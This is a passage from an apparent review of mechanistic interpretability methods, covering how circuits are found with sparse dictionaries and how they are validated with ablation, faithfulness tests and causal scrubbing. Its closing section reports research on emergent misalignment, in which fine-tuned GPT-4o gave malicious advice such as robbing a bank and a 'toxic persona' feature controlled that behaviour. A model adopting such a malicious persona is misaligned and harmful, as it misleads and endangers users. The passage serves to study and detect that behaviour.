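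On these figures, over 80% of the features in a typical single-prompt circuit appear in fewer than half of the circuits for the same task. Such a circuit therefore mostly reflects peculiarities of the prompt rather than the task. However, the reuse measure includes only identical units, so a Texas feature and a California feature would count as different even if they did the same job. Low reuse is evidence against the claim that these particular features perform the task, but much weaker evidence against a claim about roles, such as "the model finds the state first".

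The choice of attribution method adds another uncertainty. For the same task, component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP overlapped by 0.23 on average (shared units divided by all units in either circuit), while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. For components, then, the method affected the selection more than the task did. Neuron circuits from the two methods overlapped by 0.16, and those for different tasks hardly overlapped at all, except for the two sets of science questions. So neuron circuits do reflect the task, but another method would have picked mostly different neurons. A researcher with one graph from one method cannot see either kind of variation.

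Studying a single task also can't show that the components in its circuit are specific to that task. Merullo and colleagues found that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 Medium's circuit for indirect objects were also used in a task about coloured objects, and took this as evidence of a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani object that component circuits overlap heavily even for tasks as different as addition and science questions. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, including 14 MLPs and one head that attends mainly to the start of the text. The model may need such components for almost anything it does. To rule this out, a researcher needs prompts for unrelated tasks as well as more prompts for the original task.

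### Families of prompts within one task

Circuits for the same task don't vary at random. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced indirect object identification separately for each prompt and found that the circuits form groups. They don't use SAE features. Their method, ACC++, explains why heads attend where they do, which attribution graphs leave out. It starts from the score for attention from token $d$ to token $s$:

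$$x_d^{\top}\, \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (x_d \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_s)$$

Here $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual streams at the two tokens, and $\Omega$ combines the head's query and key matrices. The right-hand side is the singular value decomposition of $\Omega$, which splits it into pairs of directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ with strengths $\sigma_k$. A signal is whatever one earlier part of the model adds along one of these directions. ACC++ removes signals in order of estimated importance until the head's attention to $s$ falls below a threshold. It keeps the removed signals as edges of the circuit and repeats the process for the heads that produced them. It doesn't trace what caused an MLP to produce a signal, a limitation roughly opposite to that of an attribution graph.

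The prompts combined 15 wordings with both orders of the names. Franco and colleagues traced a circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly, measured how many signals each pair of circuits shared, and clustered the circuits by similarity. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits formed two distinct groups according to whether the correct name came first or second, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups that corresponded to the wording.

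The two groups in GPT-2 Small share many signals, but one name mover head receives very different ones. In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a parallel pair, and the name mover attends to her name because of that mark. When the right name comes first, this signal can't identify it, and the head relies on more general signals about parallel or repeated structure. This difference fits Kissane and colleagues' finding that SAE features depended on whether the repeated name came before or after "and". The details are tentative because a language model wrote the signal descriptions, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small had descriptions that tested as fitting better than chance.

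Wang and colleagues averaged over both orders of the names, which gave them a good list of heads but hid the fact that one of those heads uses different information in each order. A single-prompt trace shows one of these cases in detail but gives no evidence of the other. Two well-chosen prompts would have represented the main families in GPT-2 Small, but Pythia would have needed many more. Nobody could have known this in advance, and Franco and colleagues discovered it by tracing a whole templated dataset.

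### Combining graphs from several prompts

A researcher with graphs for several prompts has to decide what to keep. A circuit that includes every feature from every graph grows with each new prompt. Keeping only the features that recur in most graphs gives a small circuit, but for indirect objects this rule kept the features for the template and lost those involved in choosing the name. Franco and colleagues select one circuit from each cluster instead of merging them, choosing the one with the smallest average distance to the rest. The model uses this circuit on at least one prompt, but the circuit doesn't capture variation within the cluster. They also cite Wu and Barez, who combine attribution scores across paraphrases of a single question. This should average out the effects of particular wordings, but the circuit still covers only one question.

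None of these procedures can match a Texas feature in one graph with a California feature that has the same role in another. To match them, someone has to define the role relative to the prompt, for example as "a feature for the state that contains the named city", and then look for a feature in each graph that fits.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used this approach in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* to study whether models plan. They say a model plans if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. For example, the model should complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", where "an" is correct only because "accountant" comes next. In the graph for Qwen-3 14B, features for "accountant" activate features that promote "an".

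To test the claim beyond this one graph, they wrote 458 prompts that require "a" or "an", 360 that require "is" or "are", and 411 Spanish ones that require "el" or "la". They computed graphs for all of these in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, more than 6,000 graphs in total. That was too many to read, so they studied some by hand and wrote a rule to find planning features in the rest. A feature qualifies if it is active at the last token of the prompt and either promotes the planned word or has that word in at least five of its ten top texts. Different features can therefore fill the same role on different prompts.

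The larger set of prompts changed the claim considerably. Ablating the planning features made "an" less likely on prompts where the models had correctly chosen it. On prompts where they had failed to choose it, multiplying the features' activations by five made "an" more likely, but doing the same to random features didn't. Neither intervention had much effect when the right article was "a". The planned word apparently helps mainly by overcoming the models' bias toward the more common article. Someone who traced only the accountant prompt would have found a real mechanism, but could easily have assumed that it also explains "a therapist".

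The results for "is" and "are" were similar, although planning features were more common when the answer was a small number. In Spanish, the models had few planning features, and intervening on those features had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen also tested rhyming couplets with 985 opening lines, and made graphs for at most 100 per model. Features for the rhyming sound influenced the last word of the second line, but there was little evidence that they affected the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models learn to plan in some situations but not others, rather than through one general planning mechanism. This conclusion is much narrower than the first graph suggests, and it applies to only one family of models.

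### Reading general connections from the weights

Transcoders make it possible to generalise without more graphs, because the dot product that connects two features is the same for every prompt. A similar calculation, multiplying a feature's encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, gives a list of the tokens that most directly activate the feature. Dunefsky and colleagues call this list a de-embedding. For one early feature in GPT-2 Small, the top entries were endings of Eastern European surnames, such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski".

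To find out how much they could learn from such information, they ran "blind case studies". They chose features at random from one transcoder in GPT-2 Small and tried to work out what activates each one without seeing any text. They could refer to prompts and tokens only by number, but they could compute activations and circuits on those hidden prompts and use anything derived from the weights. They did this to avoid confirmation bias, since a researcher who has already read a feature's top examples may notice only the circuits that fit those examples.

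For one feature, they picked a hidden prompt on which it was strongly active and traced its main inputs. The current token contributed through early features whose de-embeddings were all variants of the semicolon. Earlier tokens contributed through features for years, surnames and an opening bracket. A second hidden prompt again pointed to a semicolon, a year and an opening bracket, as well as words such as "Accessed" and "Springer". They guessed that the feature fires on semicolons in academic citations. They then looked at the text and found that the guess was right. The top examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

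Even here, the trace varied with the prompt. Information about the year reached the feature through a head in layer 5 on the first prompt and a head in layer 2 on the second. The analysis also missed the comma that often comes before the year. The researchers compared "(Leisman, 1976;" with "(Leisman 1976;" and found activations of 12.5 and 12.1, so the feature hardly depends on the comma. Changing one thing in the text and checking whether the activation changes is an easy way to probe a feature. With the Dallas prompt, one could replace the city with Houston, or put Dallas in a sentence about football, to see whether a supposed Texas feature responds to the state or only to the word "Dallas".

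The blind studies are a good but limited test of the method. Features in the first layer tend to respond to single tokens, so a list of the active ones reveals much of the hidden text. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore did not use that information in six of their studies (they give the total as nine in one place and eight in another). They were also trying to explain what activates a feature, which is easier than explaining why a model gives an answer. They found their starting prompts by searching 12,800 passages for strong activations, so the method still needed a body of text, though not a curated one.

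Reading connections from the weights alone is harder, because every pair of features has a dot product, including pairs that are never active together. The transcoders for GPT-2 Small have 24,576 features per layer, in a space of 768 dimensions. Two random unit vectors in that space typically have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$ in magnitude. Among 24,576 such vectors, the largest dot product with a given feature would be about 0.15. A genuine connection of 0.1 would therefore be hard to distinguish from accidental ones of similar size.

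Ameisen and colleagues call these accidental connections interference. One of their remedies is to weight each connection by how active the two features are together, which removes pairs that are never active at the same time. But this requires running the model on a large amount of text, and the resulting connections are general only for that text. Weights are more useful for checking a connection that an analysis of prompts has already suggested, as Dunefsky and colleagues did in their study of how a model predicts later years.

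### Writing the prompts after the hypothesis

The number of prompts a researcher needs at this stage depends on the claim. A pair of citations was enough to show that a feature ignores a comma. Hanna and Ameisen needed hundreds of prompts per task, about as many as a dataset-first study would use, to claim that a mechanism explains a whole task. Claiming that the mechanism is specific to that task also requires prompts for other tasks.

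These prompts can take less work to write than Wang and colleagues' templates. Hanna and Ameisen intervened directly on features, so their prompts didn't need counterfactual partners with the same number of tokens. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the descriptions of professions and objects, and the researchers corrected or discarded the bad ones. All the experiments take about one day on a single high-end GPU, not counting training for the transcoders, which already existed.

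The greater advantage of having a hypothesis is that the researcher knows what to vary. For example, SAE features led Kissane and colleagues to replace the word "and". Similarly, a researcher who suspects that a planned word determines the article would know to compare "a" with "an".

But prompts written to test a hypothesis tend to vary only the factors in that hypothesis. A researcher who believed that the order of the names determines the circuit would write prompts with both orders, perhaps all in one wording, and would miss most of the variation in Pythia. Some of the prompts should therefore also vary in ways that would be irrelevant if the hypothesis were true, including wording, subject and length. Writing the dataset after forming the hypothesis saves a good deal of work when the question is narrow. A claim about a whole task still needs nearly as many prompts, and the main benefit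 is that more of them test something in doubt.

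## Testing a circuit before accepting it

To say that a circuit produces a behaviour is to make several claims at once, and one experiment rarely supports them all. If switching off a Texas feature stops a model from answering "Austin", the feature matters on that prompt. But the result doesn't show that the feature represents Texas, that the rest of the proposed circuit is correct, or that the model handles other cities in the same way. These claims need separate tests, and it makes sense to start with the cheap ones:

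| Test | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Replace activations with the dictionary's reconstruction | The features contain the information the behaviour needs |
| Change a feature and compare the effects with the predicted ones | The proposed connections exist in the original model |
| Remove the circuit, run it alone, and remove its parts one by one | The circuit is necessary, sufficient and no larger than needed |
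| Repeat on new prompts | The circuit isn't peculiar to the prompts that produced it |
| Compare with random sets and with other tasks' circuits | The circuit is better than chance and specific to the task |
| Find an experiment for which a rival explanation predicts a different result | This explanation is right and the rival is wrong |
| Repeat a key test without the dictionary | The result isn't an artefact of the dictionary |

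### Whether the dictionary preserves the behaviour

The investigator replaces an activation with its reconstruction, leaves out the error term, and checks whether the model still shows the behaviour. Let $m$ be the measure, such as the logit difference. If $m(M)$ is its value for the normal model, $m(\hat{x})$ its value with the reconstruction and $m(\varnothing)$ its value with the activation ablated, the share preserved is

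$$\frac{m(\hat{x}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

With values of 4, 3 and 1, the share is (3 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 67%. A low share rules out a complete explanation in terms of these features, but even a high one doesn't show which features matter. The investigator should also try keeping only the error term, as Makelov and colleagues did.

Published reconstruction figures cannot replace this check. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model had a normalised error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 features active per token, and the largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7%, with 235 active features. These are averages over many texts, and a dictionary can do much worse on a single prompt. So for an attribution graph, the investigator has to check how much of the influence comes from error nodes.

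### Predicting the effect of an intervention

Ameisen and colleagues test an attribution graph on the original model with a procedure they call constrained patching. They multiply a feature's activation by a chosen factor and compute how this changes the MLP outputs over a range of layers. They then hold those outputs fixed and run the later layers normally, except that the attention patterns stay frozen.

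Some tests of a circuit can hardly fail. With frozen attention, the direct effect of one feature on another is the same linear calculation that produced the edge between them, so the result is "nearly forced", as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a graph has a chain from a Dallas feature to a Texas feature to one that promotes "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas feature will weaken the Texas feature almost by construction. Checking whether the "Austin" feature and the answer also change is more informative.

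Predicting what will stay the same is also useful. In the graph for Michael Jordan, suppressing either the features for his name or those for "sport" greatly lowered the score for "basketball" but affected the other group of features less, as expected of parallel paths.

Researchers can still claim too much after a prediction is confirmed. For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, which supports separate paths. The experiments don't support the further explanation that the model added the remaining digit to itself. That would account for the 8, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, whereas 6 + 6 ends in 2.

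### Whether the replacement model works like the original

Individual interventions test only a few connections. To test many more, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effects on later features in the original model. The sizes of these effects had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graphs, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Strong connections in the graphs therefore tend to be real, but the comparison ignored whether each effect was positive or negative.

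They also made the same change to the local replacement model and to the original, then compared the results at later layers. If $\delta$ is the resulting change in the original's activations and $\hat{\delta}$ the change in the replacement's, their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{\delta \cdot \hat{\delta}}{\lVert \delta \rVert\, \lVert \hat{\delta} \rVert}$$

One layer after the intervention, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. If the error is relative to $\lVert \delta \rVert^2$, a cosine of 0.8 implies an error of at least $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, whatever the length of $\hat{\delta}$. At this distance, the replacement model therefore seems to get the size of the change about right, with most of the error in its direction.

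Agreement between the original and replacement models gets worse over several layers. The direction drifts gradually, but the size can become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the local replacement model doesn't recompute the normalisation. Single-layer transcoders gave similar directions and a smaller error after one layer, though errors built up slightly faster in the largest ones. Both the original and the replacement had frozen attention patterns, so these figures leave out any disagreement that would arise through attention.

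A graph is therefore more reliable for a step between nearby layers than for a long chain of steps. The many successful interventions in the published case studies do not contradict this, because they were easier tests. The researchers usually changed a whole group of features, looked only at the direction of the effect, and used the range of layers where the effect was largest.

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) compared the predicted effects of interventions with the actual effects in FLUX.1 schnell, a diffusion model that generates images from text. Their graphs cover 16 of the model's blocks. They judged each intervention by the final image, which is produced after another 41 blocks that the graphs leave out, so the predicted effect was far from guaranteed. They built about 150 graphs and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention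 later worked. For ten experiments, annotators compared images made with and without the intervention, not knowing which were which.

One experiment was meant to correct the model's tendency to give an object a particular colour. At an equal budget, features chosen from the graph corrected the colour more often than the target feature alone. They also destroyed the object less often than features chosen because they were active together with the target. These comparisons are more useful than a success rate because they show that the graph improved on simpler ways of choosing features.

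### Necessity, sufficiency and size

The faithfulness formula that Marks and colleagues used measures sufficiency, the share of the behaviour that remains when the circuit $C$ runs alone. Necessity is the share that disappears when the researcher ablates only the circuit:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{m(M) - m(M \setminus C)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $M \setminus C$ is the model without the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. An ideal circuit scores 1 on both measures, but a real circuit can score high on one and low on the other. If a model has two mechanisms that can each perform the task alone, a circuit that contains only one of them has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0.

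Any pass mark is somewhat arbitrary. Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, count a circuit as sufficient if it keeps more than 90% of the model's accuracy. A researcher can always reach such a figure by adding more parts, so the circuit must also be no larger than it needs to be. For each part $i$, one can measure

$$\delta_i = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,m(C) - m(C \setminus \{i\})\,\big|$$

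which is the average change when the circuit runs alone without that part. A part can matter here and still be dispensable in the full model, where others may take over from it.

Judging whether a change is too small to justify keeping a part requires a comparison. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record the change. They repeat this many times to estimate how much an unnecessary edge typically matters. If an edge of the original circuit matters no more than that, it is probably unnecessary too. In GPT-2 Small, the published circuit for predicting later years could lose about half its edges without becoming less faithful, and the circuit for indirect objects could lose about a fifth.

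### Statistical tests

Shi and colleagues also devised strict tests of how well a circuit matches the model. If the two are equivalent, each should score higher than the other on about half of the examples:

$$\left|\,P(s_C > s_M) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\right| < \epsilon$$

where $s_C$ and $s_M$ are the scores of the circuit and the model on the same example. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the circuit has to win between 40% and 60% of the time. Another test checks whether the circuit contains everything relevant to the task. If it does, the scores of the model without the circuit should be statistically independent of the full model's scores.

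Shi and colleagues tested six known circuits for equivalence, independence and unnecessary edges. The two circuits from tiny transformers compiled from known programs passed all three tests. A circuit for induction in a small trained transformer failed only the equivalence test, and one for Python documentation passed only the test for unnecessary edges. The two GPT-2 Small circuits failed all three. In the equivalence and independence tests, a failure is stronger evidence than a pass, because both tests assume that the circuit is ideal until the data show otherwise, so a circuit can pass more easily when the dataset is small. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often these tests miss a real difference.

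A more forgiving test compares the circuit with random ones. If $F$ measures the distance between a circuit's scores and the model's, the claim is that

$$P\big(F(C) < F(R)\big) > q$$

for a random circuit $R$. Shi and colleagues used $q = 0.9$ and 100 random circuits. To pass at the 5% significance level, the proposed circuit must be more faithful than at least 96 of them. Beating 90 is not enough, because that is the expected number if the true probability is exactly 90%.

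This test is harder to pass when the random circuits are larger. The two GPT-2 circuits failed the strict tests, but they were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model, so they are far from arbitrary.

The results for necessity were harder to interpret. When Shi and colleagues removed components by substituting activations from corrupted prompts, removing either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than removing the whole model. This didn't happen when they substituted zeros. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit partly reflects artefacts of the dataset and can't by itself establish the circuit's quality.

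When a circuit consists of dictionary features, a fair random control uses only features that are active on the prompt. Almost all the features in a random sample from the whole dictionary would be inactive, so removing them would change little, and almost any circuit would look good by comparison. A fair control also has the same number of features as the circuit, from the same layers and with similar activations.

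### A circuit that passes two tests and fails a third

An invented example shows why even a fair random control isn't enough. Suppose a researcher finds 40 features for subject–verb agreement. The logit difference is 4 in the full model, 3.6 in the circuit alone, 0.4 in the model without the circuit, and 0 with everything ablated. Sufficiency is 3.6/4 = 0.9, and necessity is (4 − 0.4)/4 = 0.9. The researcher then finds circuits of the same size for naming capitals and closing brackets, and removes each set of features in turn:

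| Features removed | Loss on verbs | Loss on capitals | Loss on brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb circuit | 90% | 85% | 88% |
| Capitals circuit | 87% | 92% | 86% |
| Brackets circuit | 89% | 84% | 91% |
| 40 matched random features | 8% | 6% | 7% |

The verb circuit matters far more than the random features, but removing either of the other two circuits also reduces performance on verbs, by an average of 88%. The specificity gap is therefore only 90 − 88 = 2 points. Li and Subramani found gaps about this small for circuits made of heads and MLPs.

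Now suppose that 34 of the 40 features appear in all three circuits, and that removing only the other six reduces performance by 45% on verbs and 3% on each of the other tasks. The researcher can say that these six features contribute specifically to verb agreement and depend on others that the model uses more widely. Calling all 40 "the verb agreement circuit" would be misleading. Testing the parts one by one wouldn't have revealed this, because the model also needs the 34 shared features to get verbs right.

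### New prompts and fragile scores

The prompts for the final test should differ from those used to find the circuit. New sentences from the same templates show whether the circuit depends on particular names or nouns. New templates are a harder test, since a circuit can depend on a detail shared by every sentence from the original templates, such as the word "and".

A circuit can have a good average score on new prompts and still fail on many of them. When Miller and colleagues tested the circuit for indirect objects on individual prompts, the middle half of the faithfulness scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. A few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent. Such scores can arise when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. If the model's is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%.

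The order of averaging affects a circuit's score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the differences first gives 2.5 for both, so the circuit scores 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the differences first, and Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages instead gave substantially higher scores.

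The 87% figure for this circuit came from mean-ablating whole heads at specified token positions. Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, which better suits a hypothesis about connections, and the median score rose well above 100%. Ablating at every token position lowered the scores. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit ranked the wrong name above the correct one.

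Setting a connection to zero and replacing it with its value on another prompt can also lead to opposite conclusions about whether it matters. In one of the tiny compiled transformers, an attention head uses the position of each token, which doesn't vary between prompts. Setting the connection that carries this information to zero destroys the information, so the connection looks essential, but using its value from another prompt changes nothing, so it looks irrelevant. This explains much of ACDC's poor performance with corrupted prompts on these models, because Conmy and colleagues had judged it against circuits that included such connections. When Miller and colleagues left out the connections that resampling can't detect, ACDC and two other algorithms recovered the circuits perfectly.

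Zero and mean ablation can give very different results for dictionary features, because features have thresholds. Suppose a feature is active only when its input exceeds 3, and its only input comes from a head that contributes between 4.9 and 5.1 on every prompt. Zero ablation of the head turns the feature off, whereas mean ablation hardly changes it. A researcher who tried only zero ablation could easily conclude, wrongly, that the head detects whatever the feature represents.

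Miller and colleagues recommend matching the test to the claim about the circuit. If the circuit is defined by its connections, the test should ablate connections, and if it is defined at particular tokens, the test should ablate at those tokens. The replacement value depends on the question. For example, zeros are appropriate if the circuit is supposed to include the decision to output a name at all, and averages are appropriate if it only has to choose between two names.

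### Testing a hypothesis against its rivals

A circuit can pass all these tests even when the researcher's explanation of it is wrong. In 2022, Chan and colleagues proposed causal scrubbing to test the explanation itself. The researcher writes the explanation as a simple graph of variables and specifies which part of the model represents each one. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes the method as then intervening on every connection in the network. Connections outside the circuit get activations from random inputs, while those inside it get activations from other inputs with the same value of the relevant variable. If the explanation is right, the model should still show the behaviour.

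Suppose there are two hypotheses about a group of features in the Dallas prompt. They may represent only the state, or they may represent the city, which the model associates directly with Austin. Replacing their activations with those from a prompt about Houston wouldn't clearly distinguish the hypotheses. The first predicts that the answer will still be "Austin", and the second may too, since Houston is also associated with Austin. Activations from a prompt about Oakland wouldn't settle it either, because both hypotheses predict "Sacramento". A better experiment would put the features into a prompt with a different question, such as which state borders the one containing the city. If they represent the state, they should affect that answer too.

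*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) reports a simple use of causal scrubbing to test whether 11 channels in the network represent only the position of the cheese in a maze. Replacing their activations with ones from another maze hardly changed the network's behaviour if the cheese was in the same place, but changed it significantly if the cheese was elsewhere. As a control, the researchers also resampled 11 other channels chosen at random.

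The score is the increase in average loss, which *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) writes as

$$\Delta L = \mathbb{E}\big[L(f_{\text{scrubbed}}(x))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x))\big]$$

A value near zero supports the hypothesis, and a large positive one shows that the intervention destroyed something the hypothesis left out.

A good score isn't conclusive. A hypothesis that treats no two inputs as equivalent passes automatically, because the only permitted replacement is the original activation. The test also can't distinguish between explanations that always permit the same replacements. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) discusses a case where part of the model computes $1/x$ but one hypothesis is that it represents $x$. For positive numbers, either value determines the other, so resampling can't reveal the difference.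 Allowing only linear translations between the model's activations and the hypothesized values would exclude the wrong hypothesis.

Researchers disagree about how strict causal scrubbing is. Miller and colleagues describe it as rigorous but often impractical, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. The 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* ranks it as the most permissive of three formal methods. The strictest, full causal abstraction, requires the model and the hypothesis to agree under a wider range of interventions.

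### Tests that don't use the dictionary

Tests that intervene on features all depend on the same dictionary. If it has split one variable into ten features or merged two into one, ablating a feature, running a circuit of features and resampling a feature can all give misleading results for the same reason. Researchers can avoid this by editing the prompt and patching whole activations, as Kissane and colleagues did to test their hypothesis about "and". They can also use labelled examples to find a direction for the proposed variable.

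A 2025 benchmark suggests that the second option is often better for testing a known variable. *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compares interpretability methods on four tasks and five models, with one track for finding circuits and another for locating variables. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on the benchmark, explains the scoring. The circuit track uses the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so researchers can't report only the size that gives the best result. The variable track changes a proposed variable inside the model and checks whether the output changes as it should.

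Attribution methods and methods that learn which parts to mask did best at finding circuits. Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best at locating variables. It is a supervised method that learns which directions to swap between prompts so that the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons.

This result counts against the claim that a dictionary contains the model's own variables as separate features. It matters less when features are used to form hypotheses, because DAS needs a proposed variable and suitable training examples to begin with. The two methods could work well together, with researchers using SAE features to propose a variable and DAS to test whether the model has it.

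In the later competition, nonlinear methods located variables much better than earlier entries had. Their flexibility may also be a weakness, because a nonlinear translation can make more hypotheses fit the same activations. Combining several methods and filtering out parts with unstable contributions helped with finding circuits.

### Interventions that mislead

Removing part of a circuit may have little effect because another part of the model compensates, as the backup heads in GPT-2 Small do. Ameisen and colleagues point out that features that were inactive at first could do the same. Constrained patching prevents later features within the patched range of layers from reacting, which makes a direct effect easier to see but hides any compensation there. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a version that allows these reactions by recomputing the features at each layer, but repeated encoding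 and decoding can cause errors to build up.

An intervention can also work through a route the model doesn't normally use. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites an earlier study by Makelov and colleagues that demonstrated this with patching. Suppose an activation has two components. The first is 1 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one, but nothing later in the model depends on it. The second affects the answer but is 0 on both prompts. Patching only along the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the corrupted activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The answer changes because the patch activates the second component, which neither prompt does by itself. A dictionary feature could have such a direction. A useful check is to patch the whole activation and see whether the effect remains.

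Very strong interventions are also hard to interpret. To change a model's answer, Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values, or activate a new feature much more strongly than usual. They suspect that weaker interventions capture only part of a mechanism. But a large change can also affect everything else. If the residual stream has a length of 10 and a researcher adds a perpendicular vector of length 50, the total length is about 51. The normalisation step then shrinks all the original contributions to about a fifth of their usual size, which may be enough to change the model's answer. Trying a range of strengths, and adding random vectors of the same length, helps to separate this effect from that of the feature itself.

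An intervention can reliably control the output without showing where the model normally computes it. *Size-Matched Nulls* also cites Hase and colleagues, who found that where causal tracing locates a fact doesn't predict which layer is best to edit.

Circular validation occurs when researchers use the same experiments to find a circuit and to confirm it. Uddin and colleagues list this problem among the limitations of their own method. Suppose that 10,000 features have no average effect on a task, but their measured effects vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest measured effect will typically be nearly 0.4. A researcher who selects that feature and reports its effect on the same prompts will make it look important, but its expected effect on new prompts is zero. The same problem occurs when researchers use the test prompts to choose the layer, the strength of the intervention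 or the size of the circuit.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) recommends running matched controls on data that was not used to select the heads, and checking exactly what the code sets to zero. It also recommends using a continuous measure that has room to change, because accuracy can remain at 100% while the model's preference for the right answer falls sharply.

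### How strong a claim the evidence allows

A high attribution score and a plausible label are enough to justify an experiment on a feature. At this stage, a researcher could reasonably write that "a feature related to Texas may contribute to the answer".

To claim that the feature helps cause the model's answer on this prompt, the researcher needs to change the feature in the original model and show that this has a larger effect than changing matched controls. The effect should appear at ordinary activation levels and with more than one replacement value, or the researcher should explain why it doesn't. The feature can be a cause without being necessary, since another mechanism might produce the same answer without it. A claim about what the feature represents also requires an experiment that rules out other interpretations.

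To support a claim about the mechanism for a task, the circuit has to work on new prompts, including new wordings, and matter more to this task than to others. The researcher should report whether the circuit is sufficient and necessary, with details of the ablation, and show the spread across prompts as well as the average. The researcher should also confirm the main step without using the autoencoder's dictionary. If the mechanism works on only some prompts, the claim should cover only those.

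A complete explanation would also leave nothing important in the error terms or in unexplained attention patterns, contain no unnecessary parts, and match the model on individual prompts. None of the circuits from trained models that Shi and colleagues examined passed all their strict tests.

Researchers disagree about how much of this to require. Ameisen and colleagues consider necessity a somewhat restrictive standard because models often use several mechanisms in parallel, and each can be worth identifying. Shi and colleagues measure how far real circuits fall short of an ideal one. Miller and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct way to score a circuit, while Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for evaluating such claims along five dimensions. Some of this disagreement is about which claim is being tested, since claiming a cause on one prompt requires less evidence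 than claiming a mechanism for a task. But a common framework won't settle how much of a model's behaviour a partial mechanism must account for to count as an explanation.

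## Investigating behaviours for which no dataset exists

When a model does something unexpected, its developers may have only one or two transcripts of it, and they don't yet know which prompts would isolate the cause. A dictionary has the most to offer here because, as Batson and colleagues argued in March 2024, it suggests explanations that nobody had to specify in advance. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have used SAEs in several investigations of this kind, but in most of them the researchers assembled a set of prompts or completions before looking at any feature.

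### Why bad advice made a model malicious

Betley and colleagues found that after further training on insecure code, GPT-4o sometimes gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The OpenAI team knew what the behaviour was but not how training on car advice had led to it.

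The team used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from a middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran the original and retrained models on 44 questions that might elicit misaligned answers, and ranked the features by

$$\Delta_i = \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

which is the change in a feature's average activation. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations at every token. A grading model scored the answers. The team kept the ten features that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of the answers incoherent.

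The steering was essential because a feature's activation rank predicted its influence poorly. The most influential feature ranked tenth by activation, and the other nine ranked between 31st and 573rd. Steering with only the top 50 features would have found just two of the ten.

The top feature is most active on speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. The team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. It led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors. Many of the other features relate to sarcasm, and one for satire did produce factual errors.

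Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character during its original training. A malicious or sarcastic character is more likely to give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens those characters and the rest of their behaviour. Few people investigating insecure code would have thought to collect examples of sarcasm.

The idea of a persona was easier to reach without an SAE. When the team trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, to give incorrect answers, it sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning. Another simple method would be to subtract the original model's average activation from the retrained model's, but this gives only one direction for steering, so it wouldn't separate malice from sarcasm. The team says, from experience rather than measurement, that it made faster progress with SAEs than with simpler methods of studying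 activations.

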